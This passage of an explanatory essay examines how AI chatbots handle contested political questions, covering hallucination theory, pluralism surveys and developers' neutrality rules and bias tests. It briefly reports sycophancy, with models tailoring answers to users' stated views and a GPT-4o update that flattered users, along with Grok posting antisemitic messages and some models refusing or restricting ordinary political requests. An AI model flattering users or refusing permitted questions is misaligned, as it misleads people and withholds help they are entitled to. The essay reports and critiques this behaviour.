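From the theorem about conflicts between a model's parts, Karpowicz draws a broader conclusion, which is that no language model can control hallucination perfectly, however well developers train it. The first proof treats the parts as bidders in an auction. Each part has some private knowledge, bids to influence the answer, and makes or receives a payment for its influence. In these terms, the four properties that can't all hold are:

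- **Truthfulness:** each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately.
- **Information conservation:** the payments add up to zero.
- **Knowledge revelation:** no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing it.
- **Optimality:** the answer is as close to the truth as the model's accessible knowledge allows.

Information conservation requires payments to add up to zero. Despite its name, it is not a ban on making things up. Ordinary auctions violate this condition. Suppose two people value a painting at €100 and €70, and the highest bidder wins but pays the other person's bid. Both do best by bidding honestly, and the payments add up to €70. Karpowicz uses the Green–Laffont theorem from auction theory, which gives the form payments must take if honesty is always the best strategy and the best outcome always wins, to show that such payments can't always add up to zero.

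The imbalance matters in an auction because the money has to go to someone, but no money changes hands in a language model. Karpowicz suggests that the payments could stand for training penalties or the allocation of attention, among other things, but it is unclear why these should add up to zero. Elsewhere in the paper, a part's payment is the amount of relevant information it adds, which can't be negative. The total is then zero only if no part adds anything relevant, so any informative model would violate conservation.

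The parts of a model also don't choose how to bid. Training adjusts them all together to improve the model's predictions, so no part has anything to gain by misreporting. Karpowicz acknowledges that the parts have no goals of their own and that real networks don't store knowledge in independent pieces. Two further proofs don't assume independence.

One of these proofs concerns a model that averages its parts' forecasts. Here, conservation requires the average forecast to score exactly as well as the separate forecasts do on average. Under common scoring rules, the average forecast scores better whenever the parts gave the actual outcome different probabilities, and Karpowicz treats this improvement as unjustified confidence. But if one part gives an event an 80 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, their average is 50 percent, which violates conservation even though it is the least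 confident forecast possible. When the parts are calibrated, averaging makes the result underconfident, as it did with the two drug experts.

The other proof covers transformers, the design behind most language models. Parts of a transformer called attention heads add points to each possible next word, and the model converts the totals into probabilities. In Karpowicz's example, a toy model with two heads has to continue "The quick brown". One head alone would give "fox" a 48 percent chance and the other 15 percent, for an average of 31 percent, but the whole model gives it 38 percent. Karpowicz calls this a lucky hallucination, because "fox" is the right word.

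The simple average is a poor standard for how confident the model should be. Adding points has the same effect as multiplying probabilities and rescaling them, which is the right way to combine independent evidence when all the options start out equally likely. For example, two positive drug tests, each 80 percent reliable, justify 94 percent confidence when combined this way. Karpowicz's measure of excess confidence is also hard to interpret. It is 1.9 in the example, but it would still be about 1.8 if both heads had almost no preference among the six possible words.

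A simpler example in the same paper suggests that a model can avoid inventing things. Someone asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model knows only that one country wanted a trade agreement. It could reply that the countries were negotiating one but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz agrees that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it unsatisfying.

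OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper on guessing, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates but would be of little use for most purposes. They also say the earlier result about facts that appear once in the training data applies only to models that have had just their initial training. Later training can teach a model to decline instead of guessing. Models therefore face a trade-off between making fewer errors and answering more questions, but Karpowicz's theorem doesn't show how many errors a model has to make.

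### Where confidence thresholds stop working

When informed people disagree about a factual question, a chatbot should treat their disagreement as evidence, which may lower its confidence. If it is still 90 percent sure and the threshold for answering is 75 percent, it should answer despite the disagreement. The threshold should be the same for every side. If a developer required 90 percent confidence for claims that help one party and 50 percent for claims that help the other, the chatbot's answers would be slanted even if it reported every probability correctly.

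A threshold can't settle a dispute over values in the same way, because there is no known correct answer to score a response against. The scoring rule, like calibration, applies only to factual claims. Zong and colleagues limit their method to questions with verifiable answers.

A threshold still applies to some facts in the scholarship question. A chatbot could be 90 percent sure that the fund's rules put merit first, or that the donor wanted to help poor students. Either fact would be a good reason to recommend one of the two. But if the committee is deciding what the rules should be, being more confident about the existing rules won't settle that question.

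Most political questions need both approaches. Suppose a chatbot is 85 percent sure that a carbon tax would cut emissions and 60 percent sure that it would reduce employment. If it hedges claims that fall below a threshold of 75 percent, it could reply, "The tax would cut emissions and may cost jobs. Whether that is worth it depends on how much you value each." This reply hedges only the claim about jobs and leaves the value judgment to the user.

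A chatbot therefore rarely has to refuse a question just because it involves values. Its developer should decide in written rules whether it also says which side it favours, because even complete confidence about the facts could not settle that.

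## Two surveys of whether people accept a chatbot's answer on divisive issues

Researchers can evaluate a chatbot's answer about abortion by asking people who disagree on the issue to rate it, since nobody can mark the answer as right or wrong. Two large American surveys of this kind seem to conflict. One found that chatbots' answers covered fewer than half of the views people held, while the other found that, on every issue, some answers won approval from both sides. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the ratings.

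### Counting the views in an answer

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OvertonBench to measure how many of the reasonable views on a question a single answer represents. They recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and 45 were about subjects such as religion, relationships and parenting.

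Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They also read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their view.

A clustering program grouped people who had voted alike on the statements they had both seen. The researchers kept the grouping with the clearest separation and counted each group as one view. On average, people approved of 85 percent of the statements by others in their group and 49 percent of those by people outside it. Some of that gap is automatic, because the program formed the groups from the same votes.

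An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is:

Coverage = number of views covered / number of views

The weighted version counts each view by its share of the participants. With the 60/25/15 split between views A, B and C, an answer that covers only A scores 0.33 unweighted and 0.60 weighted. An answer that covers only B and C scores 0.67 unweighted and 0.40 weighted, so the two versions can rank answers in opposite orders.

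One question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the program found six views on it. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, the view of 61 percent of participants that stricter laws would reduce violence and the view of 5 percent who accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. It scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 when each view was weighted by the share of participants who held it. The other seven models scored zero.

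The table gives the results for all 60 questions, with the models' averages adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one view per question | 0.17 | |
| Covering only the largest view | | 0.52 |
| Counting a view if any of the eight models covered it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Even pooled, the eight answers left 31 percent of the views uncovered (a pooled score of 0.687). Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than the weighted score for satisfying only the largest group.

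### What a low coverage score means

The answers may have mentioned more than 39 percent of the views despite scoring 0.39, because people may give a lower rating when an answer mentions their view but states it weakly or surrounds it with objections. On gun control, seven answers scored zero because no group gave them an average of 4, but they probably didn't all leave out both stricter laws and gun rights.

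The program could also count one person as a separate view. On gay conversion therapy, it divided about 61 people into 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, which together contained 82 percent of the participants, or 50 people. That leaves 11 people for the other 11 groups, so each must have had one member. Claude's unweighted score was 0.15, although it satisfied the great majority of participants. The weighted score seems much more informative for this question.

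Group size also affects how hard it is to pass. A one-person group passes if that person gives a 4, while a group of 36 passes only if its average reaches 4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may be why models often fail to represent the majority's view, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. Larger groups tended to give slightly higher ratings, which partly offsets this disadvantage.

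DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions but the highest on the other 45, while o4-mini fell from first on the political questions to second to last on the others.

All eight models are now old, so the researchers tested newer ones without another survey by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. On the political questions, its predictions gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. These scores are a rough guide at best, because the predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging a person's other ratings. The predictions also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33, while people's own ratings gave it 0.23, an error that would have moved it from seventh place to second.

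### Coverage and perceived slant

An answer can cover many views and still seem biased. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed people pairs of answers and asked which party the answers favoured. On their scale, a score near zero means people saw little slant toward either party.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these scores with their own for the seven models and 15 questions in both studies. All seven models seemed to lean towards the Democrats, and those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, was the second most slanted in the earlier study.

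Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe this as a potential trade-off. A bland centrist answer may look neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes them may look biased by comparison. That is plausible, but seven models are too few to show it. If coverage and slant were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

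Meta's Llama models fit the same pattern. According to Meta, Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but it had slightly lower coverage on both the political and the other questions. Because the differences in coverage were small, they too are weak evidence that reducing slant reduces coverage.

### Training a model to cover more

Developers can train a model directly to cover multiple perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarize them. A program compared each list with a reference set of perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it matched, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for its format.

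The program paired each reference with at most one listed perspective. A model trained with a simpler method, which let several listed perspectives match the same reference, did much worse.

Training worked well on situations like those in the training data. For one model, Qwen3-8B, it raised the score for matching the reference perspectives from 21 to 47 out of 100. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised the score only to 27, and GPT-5.4 scored 39 when asked the same way.

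The gain was smaller on OvertonBench's questions. With another model as the judge, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the untrained version when asked for several perspectives and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. These figures aren't comparable with the human ratings, because Fu and colleagues changed how the judge worked. But they suggest that asking a strong model for several views may work about as well as specially training a small one.

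The experiment also shows how coverage conflicts with brevity. When the researchers removed the reward for avoiding repetition, answers kept getting longer during training, because each extra item might earn a match and carried no penalty. The longer answers covered no more of the reference perspectives. With the reward in place, length levelled off without an explicit limit. But when the researchers made this reward as large as the one for coverage, the share of perspectives matched fell sharply, because an answer can avoid repetition by giving only one perspective.

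Neither reward penalizes a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others on the list. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can seem more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. They recommend counting the views in an answer and also checking whether people support them or can defend them.

### When the user reveals an opinion

Coverage can also depend on what the user has told the chatbot. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 Reddit threads, broke the comments into single claims and grouped similar ones. They checked how many of these groups a model's answer covered. Coverage systematically fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

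*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains that this method relies on a model to judge which opinions an answer expresses, whereas OvertonBench asks the people who hold them. In the published reviews of Mundada and colleagues' paper, reviewers asked for evidence that higher scores match people's own sense of pluralism. One also pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that most of the analysis ignores how popular each view is. These criticisms cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the drop in coverage, because the researchers compared coverage of the same threads with and without the user's belief.

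A model's overall statistics can hide sycophancy. Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot their opinion on a policy. 60 hold view A, 25 hold B and 15 hold C, and the chatbot agrees with all of them. Its answers match the population's split exactly, yet nobody reads a view they didn't already hold. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this objection to measuring pluralism only across a model's whole output. In use, it matters whether a person who has stated an opinion can still see the disagreement.

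It also cites earlier research by Sharma and colleagues that helps explain the problem. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, and reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of an answer. Their dataset, PARETO, which they released in May 2026, covers 20 American controversies, including abortion, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, and collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all.

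Five of the eight answers were the default responses of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced answer that combined the two. The balanced answer had an opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs, all within 150 words. The two sides got equal space, and each went first for half of the questions.

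The 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). A score of 0.68 is therefore between neutral (0.5) and "agree" (0.75), and doesn't mean that 68 percent of people approved.

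Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one with maximum equal approval. The definition has two steps:

- **Keep the efficient answers.** An answer stays in if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. These answers form the Pareto frontier.
- **Choose the most even one.** Among the remaining answers, pick the one with the smallest difference between the two sides' scores.

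Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. The table shows the average scores for each kind of answer across all 20 issues and the number of issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it came closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
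| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |

Grok's default answers were as even between the two sides as the balanced answers, but both sides liked them less. They reached the frontier on only one issue, compared with 17 for the balanced answers. The other four models' default answers did better with liberals, which fits earlier findings on perceived slant, but the lean varied by issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most default answers did better with the conservative side.

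The sides in PARETO are the two positions on each issue, not the two parties. This is an advantage over tests that measure only which party an answer favours, because most participants took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the general left–right division.

### How much approval balance costs

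On every issue, at least one kind of answer won moderate approval from both sides, scoring above 0.60. The best answers reached 0.70 on hate speech and school vouchers but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. Participants clearly liked 42 percent of the balanced answers they read, giving them an average of at least 0.75 across all the statements, and clearly disliked 4 percent.

Acceptance was only slightly lower when people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. The average drop was under 10 percent for both sides, or about 0.06 on the scale. The drops were much larger on some issues, including 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side.

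A one-sided answer lowers approval among its opponents far more than it raises approval among its supporters. Moving from the balanced answer to the conservative one raises conservatives' approval by 0.06 and lowers liberals' by 0.21. The conservative answer therefore has higher average approval than the balanced one only if conservatives make up more than 0.21/(0.06 + 0.21), or about 78 percent, of the audience. The liberal answer has the same threshold for the share of liberals.

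These results resemble the made-up rent example, in which everyone liked the hedging answer almost as much as their favourite. A developer who maximizes average approval would choose the balanced answer for a public split 60–40. But training on comparisons might not favour that answer, because it counts how many people prefer an answer and can miss how strongly they prefer it. PARETO can't show whether it would, because participants rated answers one at a time.

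Perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether an answer is balanced, because people rated one-sided answers that supported their position as at least as fair, on average, as balanced ones. Stray and colleagues cite a related finding from media research, the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A developer who asked only one side whether an answer was fair would therefore learn very little about whether it was balanced. PARETO's definition of neutrality avoids this problem by requiring approval from both sides.

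Another limitation of the survey is that participants judged answers to somebody else's question, which was sometimes hostile to their own position. In everyday use, someone who has just argued with a chatbot in their own words may be less patient with a paragraph supporting the other side. In the survey, answers to politically charged questions scored lower than answers to neutral ones.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

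OvertonBench's cut-off, an average rating of 4, corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's scale. The balanced answers, at 0.68 and 0.69, would fall below it with both sides. The one-sided answers scored only 0.74 and 0.75 even with their own supporters. With this cut-off, PARETO's most successful answers would usually have counted as covering nobody.

The comparison is rough, because feeling represented isn't the same as approving, but it suggests that the low coverage scores and the encouraging approval scores could reflect similar reactions. Under a cut-off, an average of 3.9 counts as a complete failure, while an average score counts it as nearly as good as 4.

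The two measures also respond differently when a developer adds a view to an answer. Suppose an answer on abortion gives only the conservative case, and the developer adds the liberal case. Coverage of the two views rises from one half to 1. Approval rises among liberals but falls among conservatives, by 26 percent in PARETO's results.

Adding a view to an answer never lowers a simple count of views, regardless of how it affects approval. OvertonBench's version could fall in practice because it depends on ratings. For example, conservatives might feel less represented once the answer includes the liberal case, and their average rating might drop below 4.

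Approval has the opposite weakness, because an answer can score higher by leaving out a view if the people who hold it aren't among the groups surveyed. Both surveys used the same question about gun control, but OvertonBench found six views on it, while PARETO had everyone choose between two. People who want some regulation and also value gun rights had to pick a side, so PARETO can't show whether a two-sided answer satisfies them.

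PARETO's balanced answers also suggest that including more views doesn't have to make an answer seem biased. They gave each side a paragraph, and the two sides' approval differed by an average of only 0.01. At least for two views and for neutrality measured by approval, this is better evidence than the correlation of −0.41, which came from comparing models that differed in many other ways.

### False balance and factual accuracy

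Some participants objected to balance itself. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Among comments from people who clearly disliked a balanced answer, 10 percent complained of false balance, compared with 6 percent for default answers and 7 percent for one-sided answers.

These complaints were rare because few people disliked the balanced answers. Balanced answers received about 3,700 ratings, and 4 percent of those were from people who disliked the answer. Ten percent of that group made these complaints, which is only about 15 comments. Far more of them, 45 percent, complained that the answer was one-sided. A language model classified the comments, and these figures exclude people who disliked an answer only mildly.

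The low number of complaints doesn't show that false balance is rare. People who believe a weak factual claim may like an answer that makes it look as strong as a well-supported one, and everyone else may not notice the problem. Nobody checked the 1,600 answers for accuracy. Participants who liked a balanced answer mentioned its balanced presentation in 66 percent of their comments and its accuracy in 13 percent.

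Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection that people can approve of an answer that isn't true. They reply that most controversies involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also expect the need for approval from both sides to push answers towards accuracy. They reason that people would object to weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, so a misleading answer would lose approval from somebody. They describe this as a question for future research.

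That pressure probably works against obvious distortions, but neither side would object to a false claim that both believe, and an answer can lose approval for including a true but unwelcome claim. Suppose an answer that cites strong evidence against rent caps scores 0.72 with opponents of a cap and 0.50 with supporters, while an answer that omits the evidence scores 0.65 with both. Both answers could be on the Pareto frontier, and maximum equal approval would select the one without the evidence.

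This would conflict with what Stray and colleagues want. They reject the idea of an AI that never changes anyone's political opinions, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. They think that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. A developer who agrees could first require answers to be factually accurate and include the most important evidence, then choose the one with the most equal approval. That might lower approval on one side, but PARETO does not estimate by how much.

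### What equal approval says about impossibility

PARETO is good evidence against the claim that a chatbot must either refuse a divisive question or alienate one side. The balanced answers addressed the question, stayed within 150 words and won similar, moderate approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues agree that any answer short of a refusal takes a view of some kind, and their definition of neutrality allows this. They don't claim to have refuted the argument that neutrality is impossible for that reason.

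The test did not cover calibration, because the issues were chosen for their conflicts of value and nobody scored the factual claims. It did not cover proportional representation either, because the balanced answers gave each side equal space regardless of how many people supported it. Stray and colleagues defend equal space partly because it protects smaller and less powerful groups. Their framework also allows approval to be proportional to each side's size, but that can defeat the purpose of balance. If conservatives outnumbered liberals 60 to 40, their approval would have to be 1.5 times as high as liberals' approval. The one-sided conservative answer comes very close to that ratio, with scores of 0.74 from conservatives and 0.48 from liberals.

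More sides would also make a short answer harder to write. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to include by how many people hold them, much as a proportional slate does. But dividing 150 words equally between the six views on gun control would leave 25 words for each, with no room for an opening or a conclusion. Nobody has yet tested whether six groups would approve of such an answer.

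## Written rules for contested questions

Approval from both sides doesn't show that an answer is accurate, so publishers, governments and AI developers also write rules about what an answer should contain. These rules differ mainly in the kind of distortion they allow. For example, a rule that excludes weak claims may also leave out the views of small groups, while a rule that gives each side equal space can make a weak claim look strong.

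### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to cover every significant view that reliable sources have published and to give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. This due weight rule is a form of proportional representation in which the population is reliable sources, not the public or Wikipedia's editors.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave guidance on how to tell majority views from minority ones. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in the main article, though it may get its own article. Even if 10 percent of Americans believe the Earth is flat, the article on the Earth doesn't have to give that view a tenth of its space.

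The policy also bans false balance, which means presenting a fringe view as if it had the same standing as the mainstream one. This ban lowers coverage because some views are left out of the article entirely.

The result depends heavily on which sources count as reliable, and editors decide this by discussion. In 2017, for example, they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable. Suppose 100 articles in reliable sources discuss a policy, and 70 support view A while 30 support view B. If editors reject an outlet that published 20 of the articles supporting B, B's share falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. The decision may be correct, but people who trust that outlet will think the resulting article is slanted. One safeguard is to have a politically balanced panel rate the sources, as in the study of Twitter suspensions.

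Due weight is also harder to apply in a chatbot's short answer than in a long article. As with a proportional slate, a minority view's share of a short answer may be too small to explain the view.

### How balance changes what readers believe

Experiments support Wikipedia's concern about false balance. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), had people read news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read an article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than people who read an article saying there was no link.

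Stating how many experts hold each view may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those who did were worse at telling the claims with strong agreement from the ones that divided economists, even though everyone had seen the same numbers.

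This is a problem for an answer that gives two factual claims a paragraph each and adds that 95 percent of experts accept the first. Disputes over values carry less of this risk because there is no expert consensus to obscure. Equal space is therefore easier to defend on whether a carbon tax is fair than on whether it cuts emissions.

### The US federal rule

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. Vought (2025) gives their wording and tells agencies how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing.

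- **Truth-seeking:** models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to suit "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

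The memo requires these principles in new contracts for language models, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way for users to report violations. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use matching political questions from each side. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

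The memo sets no passing score for neutrality. It says the principles matter more for some tools than others. For a program that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, it suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, shows how one agency has applied the rule. Since May 2026 the department has required a standard neutrality clause in contracts where AI is a main part of the purchase. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, and the clause binds their subcontractors too. The letter exempts management and operating contracts for now, a large exemption because most of the department's national laboratories operate under them.

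Vought's memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

### Where truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

Whether the two principles conflict depends on what "neutral" means. If it only bars developers from deliberately adding partisan judgments, a model can report the evidence, whichever side that helps. If it means equal numbers of flags or equal error rates, the two principles can conflict, as the fairness theorems show.

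The word "intentionally" favours the reading about purpose. But an agency can't observe a developer's intentions. It has to rely on documents and tests of the model's answers, so it may end up enforcing a rule about intent by measuring political lean. An honest developer could fail such a test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Fulay and others which found that training a model to be truthful can itself push it to the left.

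The principles also don't define ideological dogma. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases it targets. Yet whether a company's diversity programme changed whom it hired is a question of fact. A vendor worried about losing a contract might train its model to play down favourable evidence on such programmes, breaking the truth-seeking rule to look neutral.

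Truthfulness doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts, and proposes testing whether both sides approve of an answer instead. The federal rule doesn't require that test, or any particular division of space between views, so an accurate one-sentence answer with no partisan purpose could comply while leaving out most of the disagreement.

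### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told models to assume an objective point of view by default. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes that version's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". OpenAI therefore treated refusal as a possible breach of neutrality, while a more cautious developer might consider it the safest way to be neutral.

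In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec around five values, two of which matter most for contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed both would state its confidence about the facts and leave the value judgment to the user.

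In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Model Spec similar in practice to the old one. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the values often conflict, but many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when that happens.

The Spec now explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what a person wants, which could make neutrality harder. This guidance is useful if a restaurant owner asks how a higher minimum wage would affect the business. But if the owner asks whether the policy is good, a model that adapts to what it knows about the owner may lean towards the answer the owner would like. In Mundada and colleagues' study, coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs, so OpenAI should test its models with and without such information.

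OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to highly charged. A model scored each answer for five faults:

- expressing a political opinion as its own
- covering one side more than the other
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing without a good reason

GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most people use ChatGPT for something other than politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 percent of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses is political,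 0.01 percent of all responses equals about one political response in 575.

The test scores each response separately, and Phan and colleagues note that it doesn't compare how much help a model gives to matching requests from opposite sides. If a model wrote a strong essay for one side and a dull one for the other, a judge who read each essay alone could find both acceptable.

A model may also fail to follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) warns of significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. One of its examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because the model had begun to flatter its users.

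### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, lists some of the more specific instructions. Claude should use neutral terms, avoid persuasive rhetoric and not offer unsolicited political opinions. It should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description.

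To test this, Anthropic gives a model pairs of opposing requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that the law weakens it. The test measures whether both requests get equally detailed and engaged responses (even-handedness), whether a response acknowledges counterarguments (opposing perspectives), and whether the model does the task at all (refusals).

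In November 2025, Anthropic's even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for xAI's Grok 4, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3 percent of the requests and acknowledged opposing perspectives in 28 percent of its responses. A model can therefore treat two sides almost equally while usually showing each user only one. This is partly by design, because someone who asks for an argument in favour of a law hasn't asked for the case against it.

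Claude's even-handedness scores have since risen. Anthropic reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) says Anthropic reported 99 percent for its 5.5 models in October, but found no statement of how many prompt pairs that run used or which model graded it.

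The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also ran 36 pairs of its own. Its two judges rated Claude Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 36 and 35 of them, and Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35. These results are consistent with a rate of 99 percent but don't confirm it, because a model with a true rate of 92 percent would still be even-handed on all 36 pairs about one time in 20.

Its repeated trials show that testing each pair once may not be enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of one email request in seven of ten tries and the Democratic version in one of ten, so a single try at each would often have missed the difference.

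Symmetrical refusals are another weak point. A model that declines both requests in a pair treats the two sides equally but helps neither. When The Stochastic Parrot asked yes-or-no questions, Sonnet 5.5 declined in 6 of 24 responses and Haiku 5.5 in 7. Declining to give a one-word verdict on a contested question may be sensible, but an even-handedness score doesn't show how often a model does it, so the developer has to publish the refusal rate as well.

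None of Anthropic's three measures checks whether the arguments are true. Two essays can be equally long, equally serious and equally misleading.

### Google and xAI

Google has relied more on refusal. In 2024 it restricted Gemini's answers to questions about elections, which avoided mistakes about candidates but also withheld ordinary information about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 97 percent shows that a Google model could handle opposing requests almost equally when it did answer.

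xAI puts more emphasis on truth-seeking. In July 2025, its published instructions for Grok told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. The condition about evidence made the rule sound safe, but it left Grok to judge what counted as well substantiated.

Grok's results also vary widely between tests. Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's evaluation, but Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent when Phan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's public dataset in 2026. The newer version may be less even-handed, or the grading may have been stricter, since the two evaluations used different models to grade the answers. A model's score in one evaluation is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, even when the prompts are the same.

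### Training for consistency

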